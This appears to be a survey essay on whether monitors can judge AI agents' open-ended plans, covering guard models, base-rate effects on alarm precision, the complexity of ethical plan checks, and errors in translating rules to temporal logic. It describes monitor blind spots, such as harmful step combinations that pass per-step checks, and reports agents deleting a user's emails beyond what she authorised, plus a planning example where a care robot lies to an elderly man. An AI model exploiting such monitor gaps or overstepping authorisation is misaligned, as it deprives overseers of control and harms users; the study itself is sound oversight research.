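# Can computational monitors judge whether an agent's open-ended plans are acceptable?

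## What is a monitor asked to do when it judges a plan?

A monitor is a program that examines what another program does and returns a verdict on it. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines it as "a device that reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict", where a trace is the record of a program's actions or states up to some moment. Those monitors check ordinary software against rules written by engineers. More recent ones check agents, which take a task from a person and choose the actions to carry it out. Most recent agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a large amount of existing text. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes them as systems in which such a model selects and orders software tool calls, smaller tasks or robot actions.

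A plan is the sequence of actions that an agent proposes. It may have branches ("if the transfer fails, try again at night"), though Dantas and colleagues work with the simpler case, a finite list of actions drawn from the agent's set of tools. That set limits plans very little if it includes a command line, through which an agent can do nearly anything the computer can do. A plan is open-ended when nobody limited its actions and methods to a fixed list in advance. An engineer can work through the combinations of a lift controller's actions before the building opens, because the controller can only send the car up, send it down or open the doors. Nobody can do that for an agent that picks its own means, so its monitor has to judge plans that the monitor's makers never saw.

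Consider a medical clinic whose manager tells an agent to cut the storage bill by 30% without saying how. The agent proposes to list all the clinic's files, delete those that nobody has read for two years, move the rest to a cheaper storage provider, and cancel the contract with the old one. It has permission to take every step, and the plan would cut the bill by the required amount. But suppose the unread files include the records of former patients, which the law requires the clinic to keep for much longer than two years. Neither the patients nor the law appears in the plan, so somebody who read it carefully but knew nothing else would think it was sensible.

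### What goes in and what comes out

A monitor that judges plans needs, in some form, the task, the plan, the context in which the plan would run, and the rules. Systems differ in how much of this they supply. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer, and gave its monitors the user's instruction, the current screen and the agent's proposed next action. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a guard model, a language model trained to label text or actions as safe or unsafe, that also reads descriptions of the agent's tools and the history of what the agent has done so far. The context that matters most is often about people. In an example from *Owner-Harm* (2026), forwarding an email to an outside address is harmless if the owner of the data trusts that address and a leak if not. A monitor that sees only the action cannot tell whether the owner trusts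 the address.

The simplest output is yes or no. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan use three labels: allowed, unrelated (off the task but harmless) and unsafe. Besides a verdict, the guard model in *StepGuard* outputs whether the situation contains a source of risk, the type of risk, and optionally the step where things went wrong. The risk is separate from the verdict because an agent may encounter a risk and handle it correctly. The monitor in *PSG-Agent* (2025) reads the whole plan and can pass it, pass it with extra limits on how it runs, send it back for replanning, or refuse it. For the clinic, sending the plan back would be the useful answer, since most of it is fine.

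Leucker and Schallhart argue that a monitor needs a third possible output, "inconclusive". Suppose the clinic had the rule "make a backup before deleting anything". When the agent has only listed the files, it has neither kept nor broken the rule, so a monitor limited to "true" and "false" would have to give a verdict that the next step could prove wrong. If the agent then makes a backup, the verdict is true, and if it deletes something first, the verdict is false. Later steps can't change either verdict.

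Monitors also differ in when they act. Before execution, nothing has gone wrong yet, but the monitor must predict what will happen. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) defines the job as judging an action without access to its actual consequences. Runtime monitoring checks actions while the agent carries out the plan, which replaces some of the prediction with observation. In the clinic, a runtime monitor would see the list of files, which the plan does not contain, and might find patients' names in it. But if it lets the second step begin, the records start to disappear. A monitor that works after execution has the complete trace and can explain the loss, which helps other clinics avoid the same mistake.

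When a monitor checks one action at a time, steps that each pass can together break a policy. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes this weakness formally. For example, if the clinic's old provider keeps backups, the deletion is reversible until the agent cancels the contract, a step that looks like routine paperwork. Blocking a step also leaves the task unfinished, because the agent still needs to cut the bill. Dantas and colleagues therefore measure the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a safety condition.

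### Relevant, safe, acceptable

The question "Is this plan all right?" combines three judgements, and the answers can differ. A step is relevant to the task if it serves the task and stays within what the person authorised. A plan is safe if it breaks none of the conditions on a written list. A plan is acceptable if the people entitled to decide would allow it if they understood what it does, so acceptability, unlike safety, doesn't depend on a list.

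Suppose the clinic has two written conditions. Patient data may go only to providers on an approved list, which includes the cheaper provider, and nobody may delete a file that anyone has opened in the past year. Small changes to the plan then produce different combinations of verdicts on the two conditions.

| Plan | Relevant to the task? | Safe? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original: list, delete the unread files, move the rest, cancel | Yes | Yes | No, it destroys records the clinic must keep |
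| Move everything to a provider that is not on the list | Yes | No | No |
| Move everything to the approved provider, and also close some unused email accounts | Not the last step | Yes | Depends on the manager, whom nobody asked |
| Move everything to the approved provider, and delete exact duplicates of scans that a nurse opened last month | Yes | No | Very likely yes |

The third row is common in practice. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, begin with a user who asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes its recommendations but also archives and deletes some emails. Nothing important is lost, but she did not ask it to do this. Agents overstepped their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 test runs. In matched pairs of tasks, the rate was 17.9% where overstepping caused direct harm and 20.8% where it did not, so a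 monitor that looks only for harm would approve many of these cases. The study also distinguishes between access rights and the user's agreement, which are both often called "permission". The clinic's system lets the agent delete any file, but that does not mean the manager has agreed to any particular deletion.

Judging whether a plan is safe can be a poor substitute for judging whether it is authorised. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) held each operation fixed and changed only the evidence about who had permitted it. For example, a refund is allowed while a delegation is active and forbidden once somebody has revoked the delegation. A guard model with a fixed list of content-safety categories approved all 80 allowed requests and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. This is hardly a fault in the model, since its makers built it to detect dangerous content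 and a refund is not dangerous.

In the last row of the table, the plan breaks a condition and is acceptable anyway. *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (Jones, Wray and Laird, 2026) argues that such cases are unavoidable, because agents in open environments will meet situations in which no course of action satisfies every rule, norm and order. In one of the paper's simulations, an uncrewed ship with dwindling fuel searches for a sailor who has fallen overboard. A policy that weighs rescue against the order to return to base does well on average, but it sometimes sends the ship home after the ship has spotted the sailor. Most people would call that wrong, regardless of how much fuel is left.

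Ning and colleagues combine several of these judgements into a single label. They count an action as aligned if it serves the user's instruction (rather than, say, one that an attacker has planted in a web page), has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and can reasonably be seen as contributing to the task. It need not be the best action or even a successful one. The single label makes scoring convenient, but a monitor's overall score then mixes how well it detects irrelevant clicks with how well it detects destroyed data, and the clinic cares far more about the destroyed data.

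### Two senses of relevance

Relevance to the task is a property of a step. There is another kind, relevance to the verdict, which is a property of a fact: a fact is relevant to the verdict if knowing it would change the judgement of the plan. Write $V(p, C)$ for the correct verdict on plan $p$ given the known context $C$. A fact $f$ is relevant to the verdict when

$$V(p, C \cup \{f\}) \neq V(p, C).$$

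The two kinds differ in the clinic example. Deleting old files is highly relevant to the task of cutting the storage bill. The law on patient records doesn't help cut the bill, but it determines whether the plan is acceptable. An agent could diligently search for everything relevant to its task and easily never find that law.

Under this definition, whether a fact is relevant depends on what else is in $C$. The law changes nothing if the unread files are all old staff rotas, or if a hospital archive holds the complete originals and that satisfies the law. Patient records among the unread files may look harmless to someone who doesn't know about the law. The law and the presence of patient records can each leave the verdict unchanged on their own but reverse it together, so a monitor that tested candidate facts one at a time could discard both.

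Jones and colleagues describe a case where a single outside fact is enough to change which plan is acceptable. Their simulated ship can stop only one of four pirate attacks, and it chooses by weighing the likely ransom against the chance of arriving in time. Then command reports in a memo that merchant ships of every size are now getting water cannons, which can fend off typical attacks. The ship's available actions stay the same, but if it ignores the memo, it will protect vessels that could have defended themselves and leave others exposed. The same news would deserve less weight if it came from a random social media post, so the monitor has to judge a fact's source as well as its relevance.

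Most tests of monitors supply the relevant information, so they provide little evidence about whether a monitor would look for a retention law that nobody had mentioned. That difficulty is part of what philosophers call the frame problem. Jing and colleagues gave the monitor the policy and the evidence about permission, sometimes with irrelevant evidence mixed in. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan had people label each action using exactly the information that the monitor would receive. Both are fair ways to test judgement.

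### How often the alarms are right

A monitor can fail by passing an unacceptable plan or by flagging an acceptable one. Its recall is the share of unacceptable plans that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of acceptable plans that it flags. Many monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that setting the threshold to flag more plans also raises more false alarms. Both rates describe how the monitor performs on plans already known to be acceptable or unacceptable. The person who receives an alarm needs a different number, the precision, which is the share of flagged plans that are unacceptable.

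Suppose agents submit 10,000 plans and 10 of them are unacceptable. The monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, which sounds good. It catches 9 of the 10. It also flags 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100. Of its 109 or so alarms, 9 are right, so the precision is about 8%. In general, with base rate $b$ (the share of plans that are unacceptable), recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$,

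$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}.$$

When $b$ is small, precision depends almost entirely on the false positive rate. Perfect recall would raise the precision only to 9%, whereas a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise it to 47%. Plain accuracy is misleading here because a program that approved every plan would be right 99.9% of the time, while the monitor, with its hundred false alarms, is right 99.0% of the time.

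The argument comes from computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small office network with two attacks a day among a million log records. Even a detector that caught every attack would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. At one in 1,000, about 2% would be correct, and Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring the alarms long before accuracy fell that low.

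Detectors for agents also lose precision when failures are rare. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 97% to 99% on a test set in which 87% of the runs were failures. It calculates that a detector with 63% recall and a 10% false positive rate would have a precision of 25% if one run in twenty failed, and 6% if one in a hundred did. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) would raise about twelve false alerts for every true one if attackers had hijacked 2% of runs. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can predict unethical actions before an agent takes them. No model met the standard it calls lenient, which was to miss no more than a quarter of the bad cases and be right in at least 70% of alarms when 8% of cases are bad.

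Whether 8% precision is bad depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person spends ten minutes on each flagged plan, reviewing the clinic's 109 alarms takes about 18 hours and stops nine disasters, which many organisations would consider worthwhile. But Axelsson's worry also applies to the reviewer, who may be approving everything by the sixtieth false alarm. If an alarm blocks the plan automatically, the clinic loses a hundred pieces of legitimate work.

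Experiments can measure how often a monitor judges open-ended plans correctly, on which plans, and compared with whom, but they can't settle whether monitors can judge such plans in general. Working out how often a monitor is right requires both its error rates and an estimate of the base rate. The type of plan matters because an average can hide large differences between types. The best monitor that Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tested judged all 49 ordinary desktop actions correctly, but none of their four monitors got more than 57% right on 58 actions from tasks with a hazard hidden in the environment.

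A monitor can be compared with a baseline that approves every plan, but a better baseline is a person given the same information and the same few minutes. The correct answers also come from people, and people disagree. Jing and colleagues had three security experts label 200 cases, each with its policy and evidence attached, and all three agreed on 186. If experts disagree on 7% of cases this well specified, a false positive rate of 1% may be too low for anyone to measure currently when the task is judging whether open-ended plans are acceptable.

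## How is a plan judged when every action and consequence has been modelled?

A program can judge a plan most easily when someone has already described the world as a finite list of facts and specified exactly how each action changes them. The monitor then doesn't have to interpret a screen or look for missing laws, so it needs only a principle and enough time to apply it. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) analyses this case for six ethical principles and proves how computationally hard it is to check a plan against each one.

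### A world made of facts

Their formalism extends SAS+, a notation for describing tasks in automated planning. SAS+ represents the world with state variables, each with a finite number of possible values. A model of the clinic that wants to cut its storage bill might have one variable for the old patient records (kept or deleted) and another for the contract with the old provider (active or cancelled). A fact pairs a variable with a value, such as "records = deleted", and a state gives every variable a value. Each action has a precondition, which must hold for the agent to take it, and effects, which set variables to new values. For example, the agent can cancel the contract only while it is active.

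The model can also include events that the agent doesn't carry out, each of which happens at a fixed time if its precondition holds. For example, the old provider might erase its backups at step 30 if the clinic has cancelled the contract by then. The model also specifies a starting state and a goal, and a plan has to be possible from that state and end with the goal true. Nothing in the model is random, so a program can work out the final state by going through the plan step by step.

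For the moral part, a utility function $u$ assigns a number to each of the agent's actions and to each fact. Negative numbers mean bad, zero means neutral and positive numbers mean good. The utility of a state $s$ is the sum over the facts that hold in it:

$$u(s) = \sum_{f \text{ holds in } s} u(f).$$

This sum doesn't include the utilities of the actions themselves, which may even conflict with it. Lindner and colleagues allow an action to count as neutral when all its effects are bad, because under deontology an act is right or wrong regardless of its effects.

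### Two trolleys, six principles

The test cases are two versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In the lever case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five men, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a bridge onto the track. He dies, and his body stops the trolley.

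The lever model has four variables: the one man, the five men, the trolley and the lever. The only action, pulling the lever, has utility 0. At time 1 an outside event moves the trolley onto the track the lever selects, and at time 2 it kills whoever is there. The five men count for 5 if they are alive and −5 if they are dead, and the one man counts for 1 or −1. The footbridge model has two variables, one for the five men and one for the big man, who is either "on the bridge" or "dead on the track". Pushing him changes his value from "on the bridge" to "dead on the track" and has utility −1. At time 1 the trolley kills the five if he is still on the bridge. The utilities for the men are the same as in the lever model, and the goal in both models is that the five live.

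In both cases, acting gives a total of 5 − 1 = 4 and doing nothing gives 1 − 5 = −4. A principle based only on totals therefore gives the same verdict on both, although many people think pulling the lever is permissible and pushing the man is not.

Write $a_0, \dots, a_{n-1}$ for the actions of a plan and $s_n$ for its final state. Deontology permits the plan if none of its actions is bad in itself:

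$$u(a_i) \geq 0 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Pulling the lever passes and pushing the man fails, because the modellers gave pulling a 0 and pushing a −1.

Utilitarianism permits a plan if no reachable state is better than the one in which the plan ends:

$$u(s_n) \geq u(s') \quad \text{for every reachable state } s'.$$

Pulling and pushing both pass because each scores 4, while doing nothing scores −4 and fails. A state with all six men alive would score 6, but no plan can reach it because the trolley moves whatever the bystander does.

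The do-no-harm principle forbids an agent from causing harm, meaning harm that would not have happened without its actions. A plan passes if every bad fact in its final state would still hold whichever of its actions were replaced with doing nothing. Pulling fails because the man on the side track would live without the pull, and pushing fails for the same reason. Doing nothing passes even though five men die, because there is no action to replace.

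Under the Asimovian principle, named after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, an agent is also responsible for harm it fails to prevent. The principle forbids a plan if its final state contains any harm that another plan would have avoided. In the trolley cases, a monitor applying this principle would reject every option, including inaction, because each choice leads to a death that the other would have prevented.

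The do-no-instrumental-harm principle permits harm as a side effect but not as a means to the goal. The test is to delete the bad effect from the plan, keep everything else, and check whether the agent still reaches the goal. If the agent pulls the lever and the man on the side track survives, the five survive too, because the trolley is still on his track and not on theirs. His death is therefore a side effect, and the principle permits pulling the lever. If pushing the big man off the bridge did not have the effect "dead on the track", he would stay on the bridge and the trolley would kill the five. His death is therefore a means, and the principle forbids pushing him.

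The principle of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, has five conditions in this version. The plan must pass deontology and do-no-instrumental-harm, the goal must include something good and nothing bad, and the final state must have a total above zero. Pulling the lever meets all five, but pushing the man breaks the first two because the act is bad and the harm is a means to the goal.

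| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Utilitarianism | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Do-no-harm | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Asimovian | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Double effect | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The doctrine of double effect comes closest to what most people say about these cases, and it would also suit a monitor better than utilitarianism. It requires only that the good outweigh the bad, whereas a utilitarian monitor would refuse a plan that cuts the clinic's bill by 30% and harms nobody if another plan had a slightly higher total utility.

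Because the program checks explicit conditions, it can also explain its judgements. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*, applied the method to a care robot that wants an elderly man to exercise. The robot can beg him or lie that its owners will scrap it if he doesn't stay healthy. When a person asks about begging, the program makes a new plan that includes it and compares the two. Under deontology, it reports that the original plan, which uses the lie, is impermissible because lying is bad, and that the new plan is permissible because begging is not bad. Krarup and colleagues had not yet tested whether such explanations help people.

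### Why the monitor has to look at the whole plan

Ethical principles traditionally apply to single actions, but a monitor that applies them to each step of a plan separately can reject acceptable plans and approve harmful ones. Suppose the clinic copies all its files to the cheaper provider before it cancels the old contract. It pays both providers for a month, so a monitor that compared utilities before and after the copying would reject that step, even though it is the safe way to lower the bill. Steps that each pass can also do harm together, as when the clinic deletes the patient records and then cancels the contract that covered the backups.

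*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) makes the same point with a salad bar. A customer who rates each ingredient separately and takes all the good ones makes only one rating per ingredient, but may combine ingredients that go badly together, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple. Rating whole salads avoids this, but 30 ingredients make 1,073,741,823 possible salads, and rating them all at one per second would take 34 years.

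The definitions of Lindner and colleagues cover the whole plan, but they count only harm that is present in its final state. An agent may therefore injure somebody as long as it heals the injury before the plan ends. Modellers who want such harm to count have to add a fact that becomes true when the injury happens and stays true. The do-no-harm principle does forbid an agent from healing an existing injury and later causing it again, because skipping the later action would have left the person healthy. A 1994 definition by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni allowed this because the injury was there at the start.

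### What each check costs

A deontological monitor looks up one number per action, so doubling the length of a plan doubles the time needed to check it. This is linear time, a case of polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes polynomial time as the formal criterion for a problem that a computer can feasibly solve.

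Checking do-no-harm takes much more computation, because the definition covers every subset of skipped actions. Suppose a plan deletes the patient records and later wipes the disk that held them. Skipping either step alone doesn't save the records, because the other step still destroys them. They survive only if the agent skips both, so testing one action at a time would not show that the plan destroyed them. A plan of $n$ actions has $2^n$ subsets. A computer that simulated a million shortened plans per second would need about a second for 20 actions, about 13 days for 40 and more than 36,000 years for 60.

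A cleverer program could avoid most of this work on many plans, but probably not on all of them, because Lindner and colleagues proved that the problem is co-NP-complete. Their proof uses 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which switches must be set to true or false so that every condition in a list of short conditions holds. It turns any 3SAT puzzle into a plan in which skipping an action sets a switch to false, and the harm disappears only if the skipped actions amount to a solution. A monitor that judged every plan quickly could therefore solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly, which no known method can do.

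Because the do-no-harm test is in the class co-NP, anyone can quickly confirm that a plan fails it by simulating one shortened plan in which the harm does not happen. If the plan passes, there may be no short proof, because that claim covers every possible shortened plan. The monitor can therefore justify a refusal with a single example, but people who receive an approval have to trust that the monitor's search was complete.

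Do-no-instrumental-harm is also co-NP-complete, but here the subsets consist of effects. Suppose a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle to make an object visible. Deleting the light from only one action leaves the object visible, so the test has to delete it from both. Deleting every occurrence of an effect doesn't always work, though. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, deleting the effects of both presses doesn't change the light's final state, but deleting the effect of one does. Double effect has the same complexity because it includes this test and its other conditions are quick to check.

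Checking a plan against utilitarianism or the Asimovian principle is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe to be harder still. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all the others. Checking a plan against these two principles is this hard because the monitor has to know whether the agent could have done better with a plan that nobody has proposed.

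The proof for utilitarianism starts with any planning puzzle and adds two actions. The first is always available and makes a fact worth 1 true. The second makes another fact worth 1 true, but is available only in states that solve the puzzle. A plan that consists of just the first action ends with a utility of 1, which is the best possible result if the puzzle has no solution. If it has one, the agent could have had 2. A monitor that could always judge such one-step plans quickly could therefore also determine quickly whether any planning puzzle has a solution. That problem is PSPACE-complete, so a short plan can be as hard to judge as a long one.

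*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) proves that it is also PSPACE-complete to decide whether a situation is a moral conflict, in which no plan satisfies all the moral requirements. Jones and colleagues expect agents to meet such situations. A monitor would have to identify a moral conflict before it could excuse a broken rule because every available plan breaks one.

These results are all about the worst case. The trolley cases have very few reachable states, so a program can settle them instantly. Because the model is finite, every question in this section has an algorithm that eventually gives the right answer, which is not true of every question about computer programs.

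### Is following rules really cheaper?

In an earlier analysis, *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, Reynolds (2005) compared hedonism, consequentialism (the family of theories that includes utilitarianism) and deontology. He found hedonism the least complex and put the other two theories in equivalent complexity classes. In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Stenseke and Balkenius (2022) report his result as exponential time in the worst case for both theories, and say it conflicts with the linear time and PSPACE-completeness that Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel found.

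The results for consequentialism do not conflict, because a computer can solve any problem in PSPACE in exponential time. The results for deontology differ because they concern different problems. Reynolds defined a condition that an action has to satisfy under each theory and analysed the time it takes to meet that condition. The monitor of Lindner and colleagues starts with a finished plan and a list on which somebody has already marked each action as good, neutral or bad, so it only has to read the marks. If the rule were instead "never put anyone in danger" and nobody had marked the actions, the monitor would have to work out what each action could lead to, which would again require searching through possible futures.

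Stenseke and Balkenius measured a similar effect in a simulation. Their agents faced ten recurring situations, each with several possible actions whose outcome values were drawn at random between −40 and 40. One agent tried every action, then searched for the best one each time a situation recurred. Another also tried every action but saved the best one as a rule for that situation, and it reached the same results with a twentieth of the computation. This saving depends on situations recurring, and nobody has saved a rule for an open-ended plan. The agents also learned by trying every action once, which is acceptable in a simulation but not with a clinic's records.

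Stenseke and Balkenius proposed the name "moral tractability" for the study of how much time, memory and other resources an ethical theory requires. Stenseke then analysed problems from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and found most of them intractable, meaning that no algorithm solves them in polynomial time. The sources of difficulty include combinations of actions, uncertain causes, other agents, logic and learning. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

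If the usual conjectures of complexity theory are true, these results rule out a check that is both exact and fast on every plan. This is less discouraging for monitors than it sounds, because a monitor only has to recognise bad plans, whereas a perfect moral machine would always have to find the best action. A monitor can also send a plan to a person when its search runs out of time, though there is no reason to think that people solve these problems exactly either.

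### Who writes the model?

The verdicts also depend on modelling choices that the principles do not settle. In the footbridge model, the single value "dead on the track" covers both where the man is and whether he is alive. If the model used a separate variable for each, his position alone would stop the trolley. Deleting only his death from the effects of pushing would then leave him on the track, and the five would survive. His death would therefore be a side effect, and pushing him would pass do-no-instrumental-harm. Double effect would still forbid it, but only because the model assigns −1 to pushing. Philosophers who write about double effect call this the problem of closeness. One can nearly always describe a harm so finely that the harm itself is not the means to the good outcome.

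Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, test whether a harm is a means by removing everything that mentions the people and objects involved in it and seeing whether the good effect still comes about. In the trolley case where a big man's body would stop the trolley, nothing stops it once he is removed, so he counts as a means however the modeller describes his death. But the test is too strict when the harm and the benefit concern the same person. If a surgeon causes a patient pain and then cures him, removing the patient removes the cure, so the pain counts as a means and the operation is forbidden. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition far from perfect and note that it becomes unintuitive when the harm and the benefit involve the same objects.

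The judgement also depends on what the agent intends. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel treat the goal as the intention. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use a richer logic with separate operators for knowledge, belief, desire and intention. Their program must prove that the agent intends at least one good effect and find no proof that it intends a bad one. They suggest adding this check as a layer on top of any existing system, even a neural network, provided that the system exposes a few parameters. For an agent that runs on a language model, someone would first have to establish what it intends, which is surely harder than running the check.

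The verdict depends on the utilities assigned as well as on the variables modelled. The lever model gives survival positive utilities. If a modeller instead assigned 0 to survival and kept the deaths at −1 and −5, the outcomes would stay in the same order and utilitarianism would still permit pulling the lever. Double effect would not permit it, because the final state would total −1 instead of 4 and the goal would no longer contain anything with a positive value.

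Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, criticise other shortcuts. Some models make the man's death a direct effect of pulling the lever, which treats pulling it as equivalent to shooting him. Others compare the world before and after and attribute every difference to the agent. If a hitman shot one of the men before the trolley changed tracks, the bystander would be blamed for his death. The lever model above avoids both mistakes, because pulling only moves the lever and the rest follows from how the trolley runs.

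The do-no-harm test has trouble with another case from Sarmiento and colleagues. Two factories run by separate automated agents discharge waste into a lake at the same time, and either discharge alone would leave a village without drinking water. They count both discharges as causes. But if each factory has its own do-no-harm monitor, which models the other factory as an outside event, both plans pass, because the water would still be undrinkable if either factory alone held back. The village then loses its drinking water.

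Sarmiento and colleagues think that capturing the subtleties of a situation in the model is as hard as formalising the moral principle. Their example is an agent that has to decide whether to make a vaccine compulsory. The judgement changes if many people are allergic to the vaccine, and changes again if most of the allergic people belong to one ethnic group. The clinic example has the same difficulty. The manager's plan has four steps, so a do-no-harm check only has to examine 16 subsets. If the model includes the former patients' records and gives their loss a utility of −10, the check rejects the plan. If the model has no variable for them, or gives their loss a utility of 0, the same check approves it. Somebody has to know about the retention law before the monitor runs, and none of these definitions address the problem of knowing which facts to include.

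## Can a plan in ordinary language be checked against written rules?

The ethical checks of Lindner and colleagues start from a finished model of the world, but agents that run on language models mostly produce plans in ordinary language or as a series of tool calls. The clinic's rules are in ordinary language too. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on closing this gap and divide the work into three stages. Somebody writes the rule in a formal language, a program checks the plan against it, and the system responds if the plan breaks the rule. A mistake in the first stage makes the results of the other two unreliable, even if those stages work correctly.

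### Writing the rule

The most common formal language in these studies is temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with extra operators for time. The main ones are G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). In this notation, the law on patient records becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{delete}(f) \rightarrow \text{expired}(f)\big).$$

The formula means that whenever the agent deletes file $f$, the retention period of $f$ has expired. The clinic needs one copy of the formula per file, which a program can easily produce.

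A formula is true or false of a sequence of steps, where each step comes with a list of the facts that hold at it. Dantas and colleagues use the version of the logic for finite sequences, because a plan ends. For a sequence $\sigma$ with $n$ steps, the two most useful operators mean

$$\sigma, i \models \mathbf{G}\varphi \iff \sigma, j \models \varphi \text{ for every } j \text{ from } i \text{ to } n,$$

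$$\sigma, i \models \mathbf{F}\varphi \iff \sigma, j \models \varphi \text{ for some } j \text{ from } i \text{ to } n.$$

A plan satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 1. Plans have a fixed end, which matters for rules that contain "eventually". Suppose the agent must eventually open every file it moves, to check that the copy works. During an endless run, we could never conclude that the agent had broken this rule, because it could still open the file later. A four-step plan breaks the rule if it moves a file and doesn't open the copy by the end of step 4.

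Here is a plan that breaks the retention rule.

| Step | Action | Has the file's retention period expired? | Does the step comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List all files | No deletion | Yes |
| 2 | Delete a staff rota from 2015 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Delete a former patient's scan from 2022 | No | No |
| 4 | Move the remaining files | No deletion | Yes |

Since G requires every step to comply, step 3 is enough to make the formula false. But the program can only determine this if someone has entered the date each retention period ends. It also needs the plan as a list of deletions, and the agent's actual plan has a single line about deleting whatever nobody has read for two years, so something has to turn that line into a list.

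Few clinic managers can write temporal logic, so many of the studies use a language model to translate the rule. The model's formulas are nearly always grammatical, but their meaning often differs from the rule's. Suppose the model leaves out the G and writes $\text{delete}(f) \rightarrow \text{expired}(f)$. Without a time operator, this formula applies only to step 1. The agent deletes nothing at step 1, so the whole plan passes. The checker's report of "no violation found" is correct for the formula it received.

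The best-known figures on translation errors come from Planetarium, a benchmark that asks models to translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a standard language for finite planning models. Dantas and colleagues report that GPT-4o produced valid PDDL for 96.1% of the problems, but only 24.8% of its translations meant the same as the reference version. The best model with extra training for the task reached 34.2%. GPT-4o is now an old model, and describing a whole planning problem is a different task from writing one safety rule. For temporal logic, their review gives a range of 44.4% to 86.11% for NL2Spec, depending on how the system resolves ambiguities. NL2Spec can ask the user what an ambiguous phrase means, which seems sensible for an instruction like "delete old files". Dantas and colleagues found no study with an error rate below 10% on open-ended subjects.

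The review also rates how far each main finding can be trusted, using GRADE, a scale from medicine that runs from High through Moderate and Low to Very Low. The PDDL figures are rated Very Low, meaning the true figure is likely to be substantially different. Seven of the nine main findings get that rating, and the other two are rated Moderate. One of those two is that models get the grammar of temporal logic right more than 90% of the time, but grammar is the less important half of the translation problem. The review also reports its own weaknesses. One person chose the studies, and a later repeat of the search turned up 11 relevant papers that were missing, ten of them old enough for the original search to have found.

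### Checking the plan

Once the rule and the plan are both in formal terms, checking a single sequence of actions is easy. A program can turn the rule into a small checker that reads one step at a time and stores only what the rule requires, so each new action takes the same small amount of work to check, however long the plan is.

Plans with branches are harder, because the program has to cover every situation that the plan could lead to. The standard method, model checking, takes time proportional to

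$$|M| \cdot 2^{O(|\varphi|)},$$

where $|M|$ is the size of the model and $|\varphi|$ is the length of the formula. Rules are usually short, so the trouble comes from $|M|$, which can double with every yes-or-no fact in the model. According to Dantas and colleagues, existing systems of this kind handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a realistic software task can take hundreds.

Checking is much faster when engineers have drawn the agent's possible steps as a fixed chart in advance. One program in the review, AgentProof, checks charts with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. In a test on 18 workflows, 55% failed a rule about where a human has to approve a step. But an agent with an open-ended plan has no such chart, because it chooses each step after seeing what the last one did, so the practical choice is runtime monitoring.

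Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, built a monitor of this type. Each of its rules names a trigger, a condition to check, and a response. The clinic's rule might look like this:

```
rule @keep_records
trigger delete_file
check !retention_expired
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the agent is about to delete a file, the monitor pauses the agent and runs a short piece of code that looks up the file's retention period. If the period has not expired, the monitor prompts a person to approve or reject the deletion. It could instead stop the agent, carry out another action specified in the rule, or have the language model reconsider. Checking a rule takes about 1 to 3 milliseconds, which adds little to the 10 to 25 seconds the agents in the tests ran per task.

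Wang and colleagues report that their rules caught over 90% of unsafe code. They gave an agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online, and wrote rules for each category. Their counts add up to 422 attempts to run code, of which the rules flagged 333. In two categories the rules flagged nothing because the agent's code didn't contain the fault that the instruction had asked for. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 attempts, or 91%. Wang and colleagues then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they could do no harm. So about one in six flags was false, even though every instruction was meant to be risky. The code test included no ordinary work, so it doesn't give a false positive rate for normal use.

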